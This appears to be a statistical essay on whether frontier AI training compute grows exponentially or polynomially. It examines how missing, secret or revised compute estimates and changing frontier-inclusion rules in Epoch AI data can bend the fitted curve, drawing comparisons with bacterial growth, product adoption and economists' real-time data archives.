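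Karami and colleagues propose comparing such uncertainties by the base-ten logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. This index is 1.2 for the five GPT models, so the upper end is more than ten times the lower. It is 0.07 for all frontier models since 2010, whose interval is 4.9x to 5.7x a year.

Epoch AI's remark that a slowing trend would fit these models better fairly describes the points but provides almost no evidence about the growth shape. Fitting a level, a slope and a curvature to five points leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. If five evenly spaced models had followed the degree-11.7 polynomial from 2020 to 2026 with a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the test at the 5% level would have detected the slowdown about 7% of the time.

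BIC would favour a bend more often, but only because its penalty for an extra parameter is just 1.6 with five points. Chance alone often improves the fit by more than that. If the true growth were exponential, BIC would still favour the curved fit about 48% of the time. Half of those curves would bend downwards, so about one exponential in four would look like a slowing trend.

Epoch AI preferred to judge OpenAI's growth from all its top models. Using more models reduces the influence of any single estimate, but the interval of 2.5x to 10.2x a year is still consistent with most of the curves in the table above.

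### How other sciences separated the shapes

Biologists faced the same problem with single bacteria, which grow to less than twice their size before they divide. Over such a short range, an exponential is almost the same as a quadratic. Iyer-Biswas, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling laws governing stochastic growth and division of single bacterial cells*, calculated that measurements must be precise to about 4% to tell exponential growth from a straight line, and to about 0.1% to tell it from a quadratic.

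They reached that precision by averaging between 4,000 and 16,000 growth curves at each temperature. Each measurement of a cell's area had an error of up to 2%, but the error in the average was less than 0.03%. The exponential and the quadratic fitted about equally well, but the exponential won by more than 11 BIC points because it needed one parameter fewer.

Compute has a much larger range, so cubics and quadratics are easy to exclude. But no one can repeat the last six years of AI development thousands of times to average out the noise. Averaging 42 models with a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude leaves an error of about 19%, even if the models' errors are independent.

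Polynomial-like growth turned out to be common in the spread of new products. In *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2019) used the Akaike Information Criterion to compare power laws, in which adoption grows as a fixed power of the time since launch, with exponential and S-shaped logistic curves.

| What people adopted | Number studied | Share for which a power law fitted better |
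|---|---|---|
| Mobile handsets | 885 | 98.6% |
| Car models | 126 | 83.5% |
| Smartphone apps | 2,672 | 79.6% |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 | 74.1% |

The curve that fit better did not always fit well. When Jin and colleagues kept only the power laws that explained more than 99% of the variation, the shares dropped to between 27% and 38%. They also tried the procedure on 168 influenza outbreaks in the United States, where they expected exponential growth, and it usually chose the exponential. This check matters because a procedure that always favoured power laws would have produced much the same table. Researchers studying compute could similarly check their test on simulated exponential records with realistic scatter and missing models.

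Their explanation is that people give up one product to adopt another. New handsets arrived at a steady rate, so the number of rivals grew in proportion to a handset's age, and its chance of winning each customer fell as one over that age. A growth rate that falls as one over age produces polynomial growth. Training runs do not compete for a fixed population of users in this way, so the high shares are no reason to expect polynomial growth in compute, though they do show that exponential growth is a poor default assumption for technology in general.

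Unlike frontier compute, handsets also have a clear launch date, which removes the uncertainty about the origin, and a direct count of users from the phone company.

Even perfect measurements would not distinguish a polynomial from an exponential if they covered too short a range. Brady and van Dam (2018), in *Discrepancies between Asymptotic and Exact Spectral Gap Analyses of Quantum Adiabatic Barrier Tunneling*, studied a quantum computing problem whose required running time eventually follows a known law as the number of quantum bits grows. They computed the values numerically, so there was no measurement noise, but power laws fitted to systems of up to a million quantum bits still had the wrong exponent. The known law became accurate only above 10¹² quantum bits. At smaller sizes, an analyst could confuse polynomial with exponential growth.

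### A similar dispute about capabilities

Researchers also disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reports that time horizons are growing exponentially. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes this. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint with nearly the same abstract, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They fitted the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, so the few models with the longest horizons had most of the influence. They conceded that data alone could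 not rule out either shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and did not challenge the exponential trend, which by then included models up to May 2026. But they found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Compute measured in FLOP does not have that problem, because a tenfold increase always means ten times as many operations. The dispute is not evidence about the shape of compute growth, because capabilities could level off while compute kept growing exponentially, or keep rising while compute slowed.

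## How do missing models change the measured growth?

Missing models have little effect on the measured growth rate if the gaps are random or affect every year equally. They matter much more if the largest recent models are missing, because the recorded figures then flatten at the end and exponential growth can look polynomial. Epoch AI's record may now have this problem, because it has apparently named no run larger than Grok 4 since July 2025, although OpenAI has since trained a model that was probably larger.

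### Random gaps, secret models and late entries

Epoch AI has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. If the other figures were missing at random, the fitted line would have the right slope on average. The slope's margin of error would be about 1.6 times as wide as with a complete record, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Coverage seems to be getting worse. In March 2026, Malik found compute figures for 1,379 of 3,237 models, so the database has since gained 494 models but only 50 compute figures.

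Over the longer run, the share of notable models with known training compute has risen. Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models had grown 12% a year since 2010, while the number with known compute had grown 18% a year. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models had known compute. This change does not bias the slope if the models without figures are typical of their year, but that is hard to check.

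Growth rates measured from one dataset can differ depending on which models are missing. Epoch AI split compute growth into three factors and found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x, which multiply to 3.6x. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Epoch AI attributes the lower result to each series missing different models.

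Secrecy distorts measured growth more because the developers of the largest models disclose the least. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, had no compute figure: the language models GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

A missing model also changes which other models count as frontier. In an invented example, the seven largest models so far used 60, 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 units of compute, and the frontier is the top five. The average of those five on a log scale is about 25 units. If the figures for the largest two are secret, the other three average 15.5. To keep five models in the sample, the analyst adds the ones with 6 and 4 units, which lowers the average to 9.8. The total shortfall is 0.4 OOM, and half of it comes from the replacements.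 Later models also need only more than 4 units to enter the top five, instead of more than 10.

Occasionally missing a model probably has little effect on measured growth. Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth rates between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, even though changing the cut-off changes which models are included. That comparison cannot detect gaps in the data that get worse over time, because they would affect all three groups.

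Late entries cause the same problem temporarily. Epoch AI adds major models quickly, but may not add their compute estimates until much later. On a chart of the largest training run so far, a late addition can only raise the line, so the latest months tend to look too flat. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg draws such a chart from Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and warns that the recent months may change.

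For notable models as a whole, late entries can instead make growth look too fast. If Epoch AI adds large models within days and small ones after months, the newest part of the record has too many large models. A constant delay between training and release does not affect the slope, because it moves every point by the same amount.

### How 18 months of missing compute can bend the curve

Suppose that frontier compute really grew 0.7 OOM a year, or 5x, from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, and that developers released models evenly over the period. Suppose also that recorded compute is correct until mid-2024 but 0.5 OOM too low, a factor of about 3, for the last 18 months.

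The shortfall changes the fitted slope by its covariance with time divided by the variance of time. The last 18 months make up a quarter of the period and lie on average 2.25 years after its midpoint. The variance of the release dates is 6²/12, or 3. The change in slope is therefore:

−0.5 × 0.25 × 2.25 / 3 = −0.094 OOM a year

The fitted slope falls from 0.7 to 0.606 OOM a year, which is 4.0x instead of 5x.

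The curvature comes from the same calculation, with the squared distance from the midpoint in place of time. In the last 18 months, this squared distance is on average 2.25 higher than over the whole period, and its variance is 7.2:

−0.5 × 0.25 × 2.25 / 7.2 = −0.039 OOM per year squared

That is almost the same as the curvature of the polynomial with an origin in 2015 (−0.042). In the fitted curve, yearly growth falls from 6.9x at the start of the period to 2.4x at the end, although the true factor was 5x throughout.

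| Shortfall in recorded compute | Fitted yearly growth | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0x | 0 |
| 0.5 OOM in every year | 5.0x | 0 |
| Rising steadily from 0 to 0.5 OOM | 4.1x | 0 |
| 0.5 OOM in the last 18 months only | 4.0x | −0.039 |

The third and fourth rows have nearly the same growth rate, but only the fourth looks like a polynomial. Secrecy bends the curve only if it changes at an uneven pace. With 42 models and a scatter of 0.5 OOM, the curvature test from the previous section would show a significant bend in about 29% of records like the fourth row's, compared with 5% if no models were missing.

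The published growth rate could already contain such an error. If Epoch AI estimated its 5x a year from data with this shortfall, the true rate would be 6.2x a year, just above Epoch's 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Bootstrapping cannot account for this because it resamples only the models in the data.

### Has any run been larger than Grok 4?

If record training compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

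Epoch AI does not appear to have published a figure for any training run larger than Grok 4's. An overview of findings on its website still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI has updated that page since 9 September 2026, because the page includes a dataset launched that day (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). But other lines on the page are out of date. It lists the largest known data centre as having the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI's November dashboard gives 1.5 million for a different one. The line about Grok 4 could be out of date too, and the dashboard does not identify a largest run.

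OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026, was probably larger. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive said the model was trained on over 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days, but doesn't attribute the figure to OpenAI.

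This is enough for a rough estimate by the hardware method. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, the range is:

Low: 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 × 0.3 = 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

High: 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 120 × 86,400 × 0.5 = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Both results are above Grok 4's figure, but neither by a safe margin. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed would double and the high estimate would rise to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would reduce the total because its utilisation is lower. For example, if half the chip time went on pretraining at 40% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, a 90-day run would come to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4.

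Infobae also estimates a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. It multiplies the same chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $2.50 to $3.50, so the estimate is not an independent check.

The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, it depends largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. If the estimate is too high, that error explains part of the apparent pause in growth since Grok 4.

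### Hidden runs or a real pause?

When a record has stood for over a year, developers may have done larger runs that are missing from the data, or they may have stopped making their final runs larger for a while.

Astra is the best evidence for hidden runs, and developers certainly had the hardware for them. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, these runs would total 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times Grok 4's compute. But a data centre of this size need not be used for one large run, since developers use most of their R&D compute for other work, as described earlier.

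The main evidence for a real pause is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Each new generation of GPT had previously used about 100 times as much compute as the last. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, says GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone if it had followed that pattern.

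Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then developed better post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

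Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for experiments. A larger model would have needed more of all three. Delay would also have hurt OpenAI's position against its competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and had seen this as "a big disaster".

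Other companies besides OpenAI also held back. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest runs kept growing at about 5x a year over that period, but the resulting models were not always the best. Epoch AI's account therefore better explains why the compute of the best models stopped growing than why nobody broke the compute record. The account is also inferred from outside the companies, since the exact compute of both GPT models is uncertain.

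Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. It cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, it could grow only if total training compute grew too. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The reports about Astra are consistent with this prediction but don't prove it.

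Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship model shrank that year.

The two explanations probably apply to different periods. OpenAI, at least, seems to have limited the size of its final training runs in 2025. By September 2026 it had probably exceeded Grok 4's training compute, and the missing estimate for Astra has since made the plateau look longer than it was. A plateau followed by renewed growth is not polynomial, because the yearly growth factor drops and then recovers. But in mid-2026, an analyst with only the recorded figures could easily have mistaken the plateau for the latest part of a steady decline in that factor.

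### Using bounds instead of estimates

A model without a compute figure can still be included in the fit if its training compute can be bounded. For example, Epoch AI believes that o3 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog a statement that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From comments like these, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model.

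Statisticians call such values censored, and a fit can include them by changing the likelihood. Let μ be the height of the curve on the model's release date and σ the scatter, both on the log scale. Each model then contributes one of the following factors:

- known log compute y: φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ
- lower bound L: Φ((μ − L)/σ)
- range from L to U: Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the normal bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The analyst multiplies the factors for all models and looks for the growth curve that makes the product largest.

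A lower bound on a model's training compute adds very little information if it is far below the frontier. Suppose the scatter around the growth curve is 0.65 OOM and the curve passes through 10²⁶ FLOP on the model's release date. The model then has a 94% chance of exceeding a bound of 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the curve to 10^26.5 increases this chance to 99%, so the bound hardly favours the higher curve. If the bound were 5 × 10²⁶, the same change would raise the chance from 14% to 38%, which would favour the higher curve much more strongly. Many of the available bounds are at 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's rules apply, and they become less informative as the frontier moves further above it.

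The analyst must also decide which censored models belong to the frontier. One way is to draw a possible compute value for each, rank all the models again and repeat this many times, but the result depends on the assumed spread of the hidden values. Using some of the bounds to test whether compute kept growing is also partly circular. For example, Epoch AI put GPT-4.1 above 10²⁵ FLOP partly because OpenAI had more hardware by then.

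### Estimating the missing figures from benchmarks

Imputation replaces a missing compute figure with an estimate, here based on benchmark scores and the method described earlier. To test this method, Epoch AI withheld the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low.

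Llama 3 405B was also the largest model in this test, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, so the test provides no evidence about accuracy at the current frontier.

The method may fail badly there, as it seems to have done for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In a later article on GPT-5, Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million, but used about $200 million in an illustration. If compute was proportional to cost, these figures would put GPT-4.5 between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three to eight times the imputed value. The imputed value would then be 0.5 to 0.9 OOM too low, an error at least as large as in the 18-month example. Filling the gap with it could produce the bend that imputation was meant to remove.

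For newer models, the efficiency gains described earlier could push the error the other way, so Epoch AI did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer questions and may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest. Many of the leading models since late 2024 are reasoning models, so the method is hardest to use for recent models, whose missing figures matter most.

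If an analyst imputes missing values, it is better to draw each one many times from its range of error and refit the curve each time, because a single imputed value would be treated as exact. Repeated draws show how independent errors affect the fit, but they do not correct an error shared by all the newest models.

### Dropping the latest months

Leaving out the most recent data is simpler, but the analyst has to leave out enough of it. The table uses the 18-month example again, and its last column gives the standard error of the curvature for a scatter of 0.5 OOM and seven models a year.

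| Data used | Fitted yearly growth | Curvature | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six years | 4.0x | −0.039 | 0.027 |
| Without the last 12 months | 4.4x | −0.043 | 0.043 |
| Without the last 18 months | 5.0x | 0 | 0.055 |

Dropping the latest year brings the growth rate closer to the truth but does not remove the false bend. The remaining six months of incomplete data are now at the end of a shorter record, where they affect the curvature most. Dropping all 18 months solves the problem, but in practice nobody knows how far back the gap goes.

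The cut also makes a real slowdown harder to detect. If compute had followed the polynomial with an origin in 2015, the chance of detecting its curvature would fall from 33% with six years of data to about 15% with four and a half.

### Filling the gaps with extreme values

An analyst can also fill a gap with the lowest and the highest plausible value and see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for the largest training run. The first four rows are for September 2026. The last row, for November 2026, is an extreme ceiling. It assumes that all of Colossus 2, a data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard with the equivalent of 1.5 million chips, is used for one run for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

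| Largest run | FLOP | Yearly growth since GPT-3 | Since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2x | 1.0x |
| Astra, low estimate | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.3x | 1.1x |
| Astra, high estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.8x | 2.3x |
| Astra, high estimate with 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.2x | 4.2x |
| All of Colossus 2 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.5x | 5.8x |

The training compute record grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Growth since then is slower in the first three rows, unchanged in the fourth, and faster in the fifth. The fifth row is unlikely because a company would have had to devote its whole site to one training run and keep the result quiet. Choosing among the other four requires facts about Astra that are not public, including the number format, so we cannot currently tell from the record whether growth has slowed.

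Extreme filling becomes less useful as the number of gaps grows. A single missing model's compute could be at either end of its range, but it is very unlikely that eight missing values are all at the same end, so the range of results is unrealistically wide.

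## How do revised estimates and changed inclusion rules alter the measured growth?

Correcting one compute estimate barely changes the measured growth rate if the fit includes dozens of models. Changing the rule for which models count can change it far more. On the same 2024 data, two definitions of a frontier model give growth of 3.7x and 5.3x a year. After four years at those rates, compute would differ by a factor of four.

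### One corrected estimate

In a log-linear fit, correcting one model's compute changes the slope by:

(tᵢ − t̄) × Δ / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the model's release date, t̄ is the average release date, Δ is the correction in orders of magnitude (OOM), and the sum runs over all the models. A correction of a given size changes the slope most if it applies to the oldest or newest model, and barely changes it if the model was released near the average date.

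Suppose that 42 models are evenly spread from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026 and that the fitted growth is 5x a year. The newest model is 3 years from the average date, and the squared distances of all the models from that date add up to 132. Doubling the newest model's compute estimate adds 0.30 OOM, so the slope rises by 3 × 0.30 / 132, or 0.007 OOM a year, and measured growth rises to 5.1x a year. With only five models evenly spread over the same period, the squared distances add up to 22.5, so the same correction adds 0.04 OOM a year and measured growth rises to 5.5x.

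The table also gives the change in curvature, calculated from squared distances as in the previous section.

| Estimates doubled | Yearly growth | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|
| One in the middle of 42 | 5.0x | −0.003 |
| The newest of 42 | 5.1x | +0.005 |
| The newest of 5 | 5.5x | +0.019 |
| The newest 10 of 42 | 5.7x | +0.023 |
| All 42 | 5.0x | 0 |

Halving the estimates reverses the signs and flattens the newest part of the curve, as a polynomial would. The polynomial from earlier sections, with its origin in 2015, has a curvature of −0.042. Halving the newest of five estimates would produce almost half of that curvature, compared with only an eighth for the newest of 42.

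Updates to the real data can have even smaller effects. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026) compares two versions of Epoch AI's notable models file, downloaded on 19 and 30 August 2026. In those 11 days, the file gained three models and lost one, but no compute value changed. Only one of the new models, LongCat-2.0, had a compute figure. At 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it was about 2.3 times the trend line at its release date. The end points of the two fitted lines imply that the estimate of growth since 2010 rose from 4.275x to 4.278x a year.

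### Errors shared by many estimates

Errors matter more when many estimates depend on the same assumption. If a developer does not report utilisation, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models of the same period. Only 63 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have a utilisation figure, so a few well-documented models may influence many estimates.

If estimators assumed 40% utilisation for every model and the actual figure was 30%, all the estimates would be too high by a third, but the slope would be right. An error that affects only some years does distort the slope. If the newest ten of the 42 models ran at half the assumed utilisation, perhaps because they spent more time on reinforcement learning, correcting their estimates would lower the measured growth from 5.0x to 4.4x a year and add a curvature of −0.023, over half that of the polynomial.

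A slow drift in utilisation would change the measured growth rate without bending the curve. Among 22 frontier models, Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilisation had risen 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. If estimators had used the same utilisation for every model, they would have measured true growth of 5.5x a year as 5.0x. Such a drift can't last long, since six years of it would take utilisation from 28% to 50%, and the measured curve would bend when the drift ended. Estimates based on counting operations avoid this problem because they don't use utilisation.

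The usual margins of error do not include mistakes shared across estimates. Sevilla and colleagues added random errors in their bootstrap, which mostly cancelled out because they were independent. An analyst could instead multiply all the hardware-based estimates from the same period by one random factor.

### Two definitions of the frontier

Under the definition in the 2022 paper, a large-scale model had to have a log compute at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. In 2024, Epoch AI switched to the ten largest models at each date. It considered the new definition simpler, closer to its intuition, and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. It also published the result of applying the old rule to the new data:

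| Rule, applied to models from 2010 to May 2024 | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.76 standard deviations above average | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Ten largest at release | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |

The two intervals don't overlap, because bootstrapping measures the uncertainty under a given rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to use.

Epoch AI does not explain why the new rule gives faster growth, but the likely reason is that the new rule became more selective over time. The old rule includes a roughly constant share of each period's models, about 22% if log compute is normally distributed. The top-10 rule includes only a few models a year, however many come out. As the number of notable models with known compute grew, the top ten became a smaller share of them, and their compute rose further above the average. A fairly small shift would account for the difference,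 since growth of 5.3x a year at the frontier instead of the 4.1x for all notable models adds up to 1.5 OOM over the period, less than one standard deviation of the scatter among notable models.

This effect also bends the frontier curve slightly. Narrowing a normally distributed group from its top half to its top quarter raises the average by 0.47 standard deviations, but narrowing it to the top eighth adds only 0.38. The number of notable models with known compute grew 18% a year, so the share would halve about every four years. The contribution to frontier growth would then fall from about 0.20 to 0.16 OOM a year. The published slowdown, from 6.9x to 4.2x a year, is 0.22 OOM, so this decline of about 0.04 OOM could explain only a small part of it.

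The exact number of models in the top group matters much less. For every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, Epoch AI found growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. This is partly because the groups overlap, since any model in the top 5 is also in the top 20. Epoch AI has not used one cut-off consistently. Its data explorer defined frontier models as the top 5 in January 2025 and as the top 10 in July 2026, while its guide to the database's fields gives the top 5. These differences should have little effect on the measured rate, though a smaller group makes the growth shape harder to test.

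Two other choices also made little difference. When Epoch AI left out models fine-tuned from an existing one, training compute for the remaining 63 frontier models since 2018 grew 4.2x a year, the same as its earlier estimate for that period. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead gave similar results.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Including or excluding two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, affects the results more than choosing between 5 and 20 models. Both systems appeared around 2017, near the middle of the 2010–2024 record, so they have little effect on the slope of a single straight line. Including them lowers its growth rate only from 5.30x to 5.26x a year. But they come just before the break in the kinked curve, where they raise the point from which later growth starts. The table gives Epoch AI's results for both kinds of broken trend.

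| Frontier data | Curve | Growth after the break | BIC lead over a simple exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two systems | Kink | 4.2x | 20.9 |
| Without the two systems | Kink and jump | 4.8x | 19.2 |
| With them | Kink | 3.3x | 37.9 |
| With them | Kink and jump | 4.35x | 44.2 |

Epoch AI reports in its main text that including the two systems lowers recent growth to 3.3x, based on fitting the same curve to both datasets. With the systems included, though, the curve with a jump scores 6 points better and has a slightly lower error on held-out models. An analyst who chose the best-scoring curve for each dataset would report 4.2x without the systems and 4.35x with them. The rate would barely change, but the analyst would describe 2018 as a slowdown combined with a sudden shift in level, instead of just a lasting slowdown.

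The test of different cut-offs seems to include both systems, judging by its growth rate of 5.27x for the top 10 and the lead of about 40 points for the curve with a jump. So although the test favors a break at every cut-off, this is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks.

Epoch AI excluded the two systems partly because their reliance on simulated games made them atypical of modern machine learning. That argument has weakened as language models have used more reinforcement learning. It would be hard to exclude a future language model from the frontier on those grounds if it used most of its compute to generate its own attempts at tasks.

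AlphaGo Zero is also the clearest case of a large correction to a named model. Epoch AI has cut its estimate of the system's training compute from roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure in Lyzhov's 2021 chart, to 7 × 10²⁰, about 1/300 as much. The system was still an extreme outlier in the 2024 analysis, so the cut probably came later. At the new value, it used less compute than Google's 2016 search for network designs and is no longer an outlier to exclude.

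The correction would also shrink OpenAI's 2018 figure for the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero from 300,000-fold to about 1,000-fold, lowering annual growth between the two systems from 12x to 3.9x. The fitted trend would change less because it used 15 systems. If they were evenly spaced in time, the leverage formula gives a drop from 11.5x to about 7.8x a year from this one correction.

Epoch AI's changelog does not mention the cut. Its three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, cover documentation, definitions and the presentation of the data, and none lists a corrected value for any model. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues reported that they had received few suggested corrections since publishing their dataset, perhaps because it had few errors or because few people had checked it.

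### Published rates from 2022 to 2026

A data vintage is the state of a dataset on a given date. The published growth rate for notable models since 2010 has risen and fallen between vintages without a clear direction. The first two rows come from Epoch AI's 2024 article, the third from the later fit described above, and the last from Our World in Data.

| Data up to | Models with known compute | Yearly growth since 2010 |
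|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 98 | 4.4x |
| May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x |
| September 2025 | 428 | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | Not given | 4.3x |

Most of the 235 estimates added between the first two vintages were probably for older models, because only about 100 could have been new releases at the 2023 pace of 44 a year. Sevilla and colleagues had expected a larger dataset to show faster growth, because the largest models, whose compute was growing more slowly, would make up a smaller share of it. Instead, the measured rate fell slightly, but by less than its margin of error.

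The rise to 4.7x is harder to attribute to new releases alone. If the 95 additional models came out about five years after the average date of the earlier ones, they would need, on average, about six times the compute predicted by the old trend line to raise the rate that much. The training-cost criterion for notable models, which was not in the 2022 paper or the 2024 article, may have contributed. Few early models were expensive enough to qualify, so this criterion mainly adds large recent models and makes the line steeper. Epoch AI's changelog does not include the date the criterion was introduced. Corrected values may also have contributed to the rise.

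The fall to 4.3x may not reflect new data either, because fifty new models would have to lie about ten times below the old trend line to cause it. More likely, Our World in Data and Epoch AI selected or processed the models differently. Epoch AI's own headline figure for the 2025 data was 4.4x, not 4.7x.

Growth rates for frontier models are even harder to compare, because both the inclusion rule and the period changed. The 2022 paper found growth of 2.3x a year among large-scale models from September 2015. Applying the same rule to the 2024 data gave 3.7x a year, but that estimate starts in 2010, so the increase reflects the earlier start, new releases, added older models and any corrections. The further increase from 3.7x to 5.3x is entirely due to the new rule.

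The closest match is between language models in the 2024 and 2026 data, where training compute grew 5.0x a year for the ten largest after mid-2020 and 5x a year for the five largest since 2020. This agreement suggests that the rate is stable, but it is weak evidence on whether growth is exponential or polynomial. Under the polynomial with an origin in 2015, average growth would have been 5.0x a year from mid-2020 to May 2024 and about 4.4x a year from 2020 to late 2026. The latter figure is within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x.

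### How economists archive revised data

Economists' standard way to check whether revisions changed a published result is to repeat the test on the data available at the time and on later versions, keeping the period under study the same. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 1999) makes this possible for figures that statistical agencies keep revising, such as national output. It records the figures as they stood in the middle of every quarter since November 1965.

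Correlations between output and other economic variables over the business cycle changed little in this check, but a 1978 test by the economist Robert Hall gave a different result with revised data. Hall had found that once the latest quarter's consumption was known, consumption in earlier quarters did not help predict the next quarter's. Croushore and Stark reproduced his result with the data available in May 1977. When they used the February 1998 vintage for the same quarters, an F test rejected it (p = 0.02).

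The result changed only when the data reflected a new method of adjusting for prices, called chain weighting. The same change largely caused one of the biggest revisions in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001). Estimated growth in business investment in the early 1990s fell from 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage of the data to 2.7% in the 1999 vintage. The new method changed past figures more than most ordinary corrections did, as did changing the definition of a frontier model.

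An archive can also show what kind of error the revisions correct. Economists say that a revision contains "news" if the first figure could not have predicted it, and that it reduces "noise" if it tends to undo errors in the first figure. Croushore and Stark found that revisions to consumption growth contained news in the first year and mostly reduced noise after that. Noise would be a particular problem for frontier compute, because a model is more likely to enter the top ten if its compute is overestimated. If such models were later revised down, as AlphaGo Zero was, first estimates would place the latest part of the curve too high and could hide a slowdown.

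No comparable archive seems to exist for training compute. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file daily, and its guide does not mention past versions. An older version of the database recorded when each row last changed, but that date does not show the previous value. Our World in Data keeps some dated copies, including a November 2026 version of *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2026), which separates reported figures from estimates.

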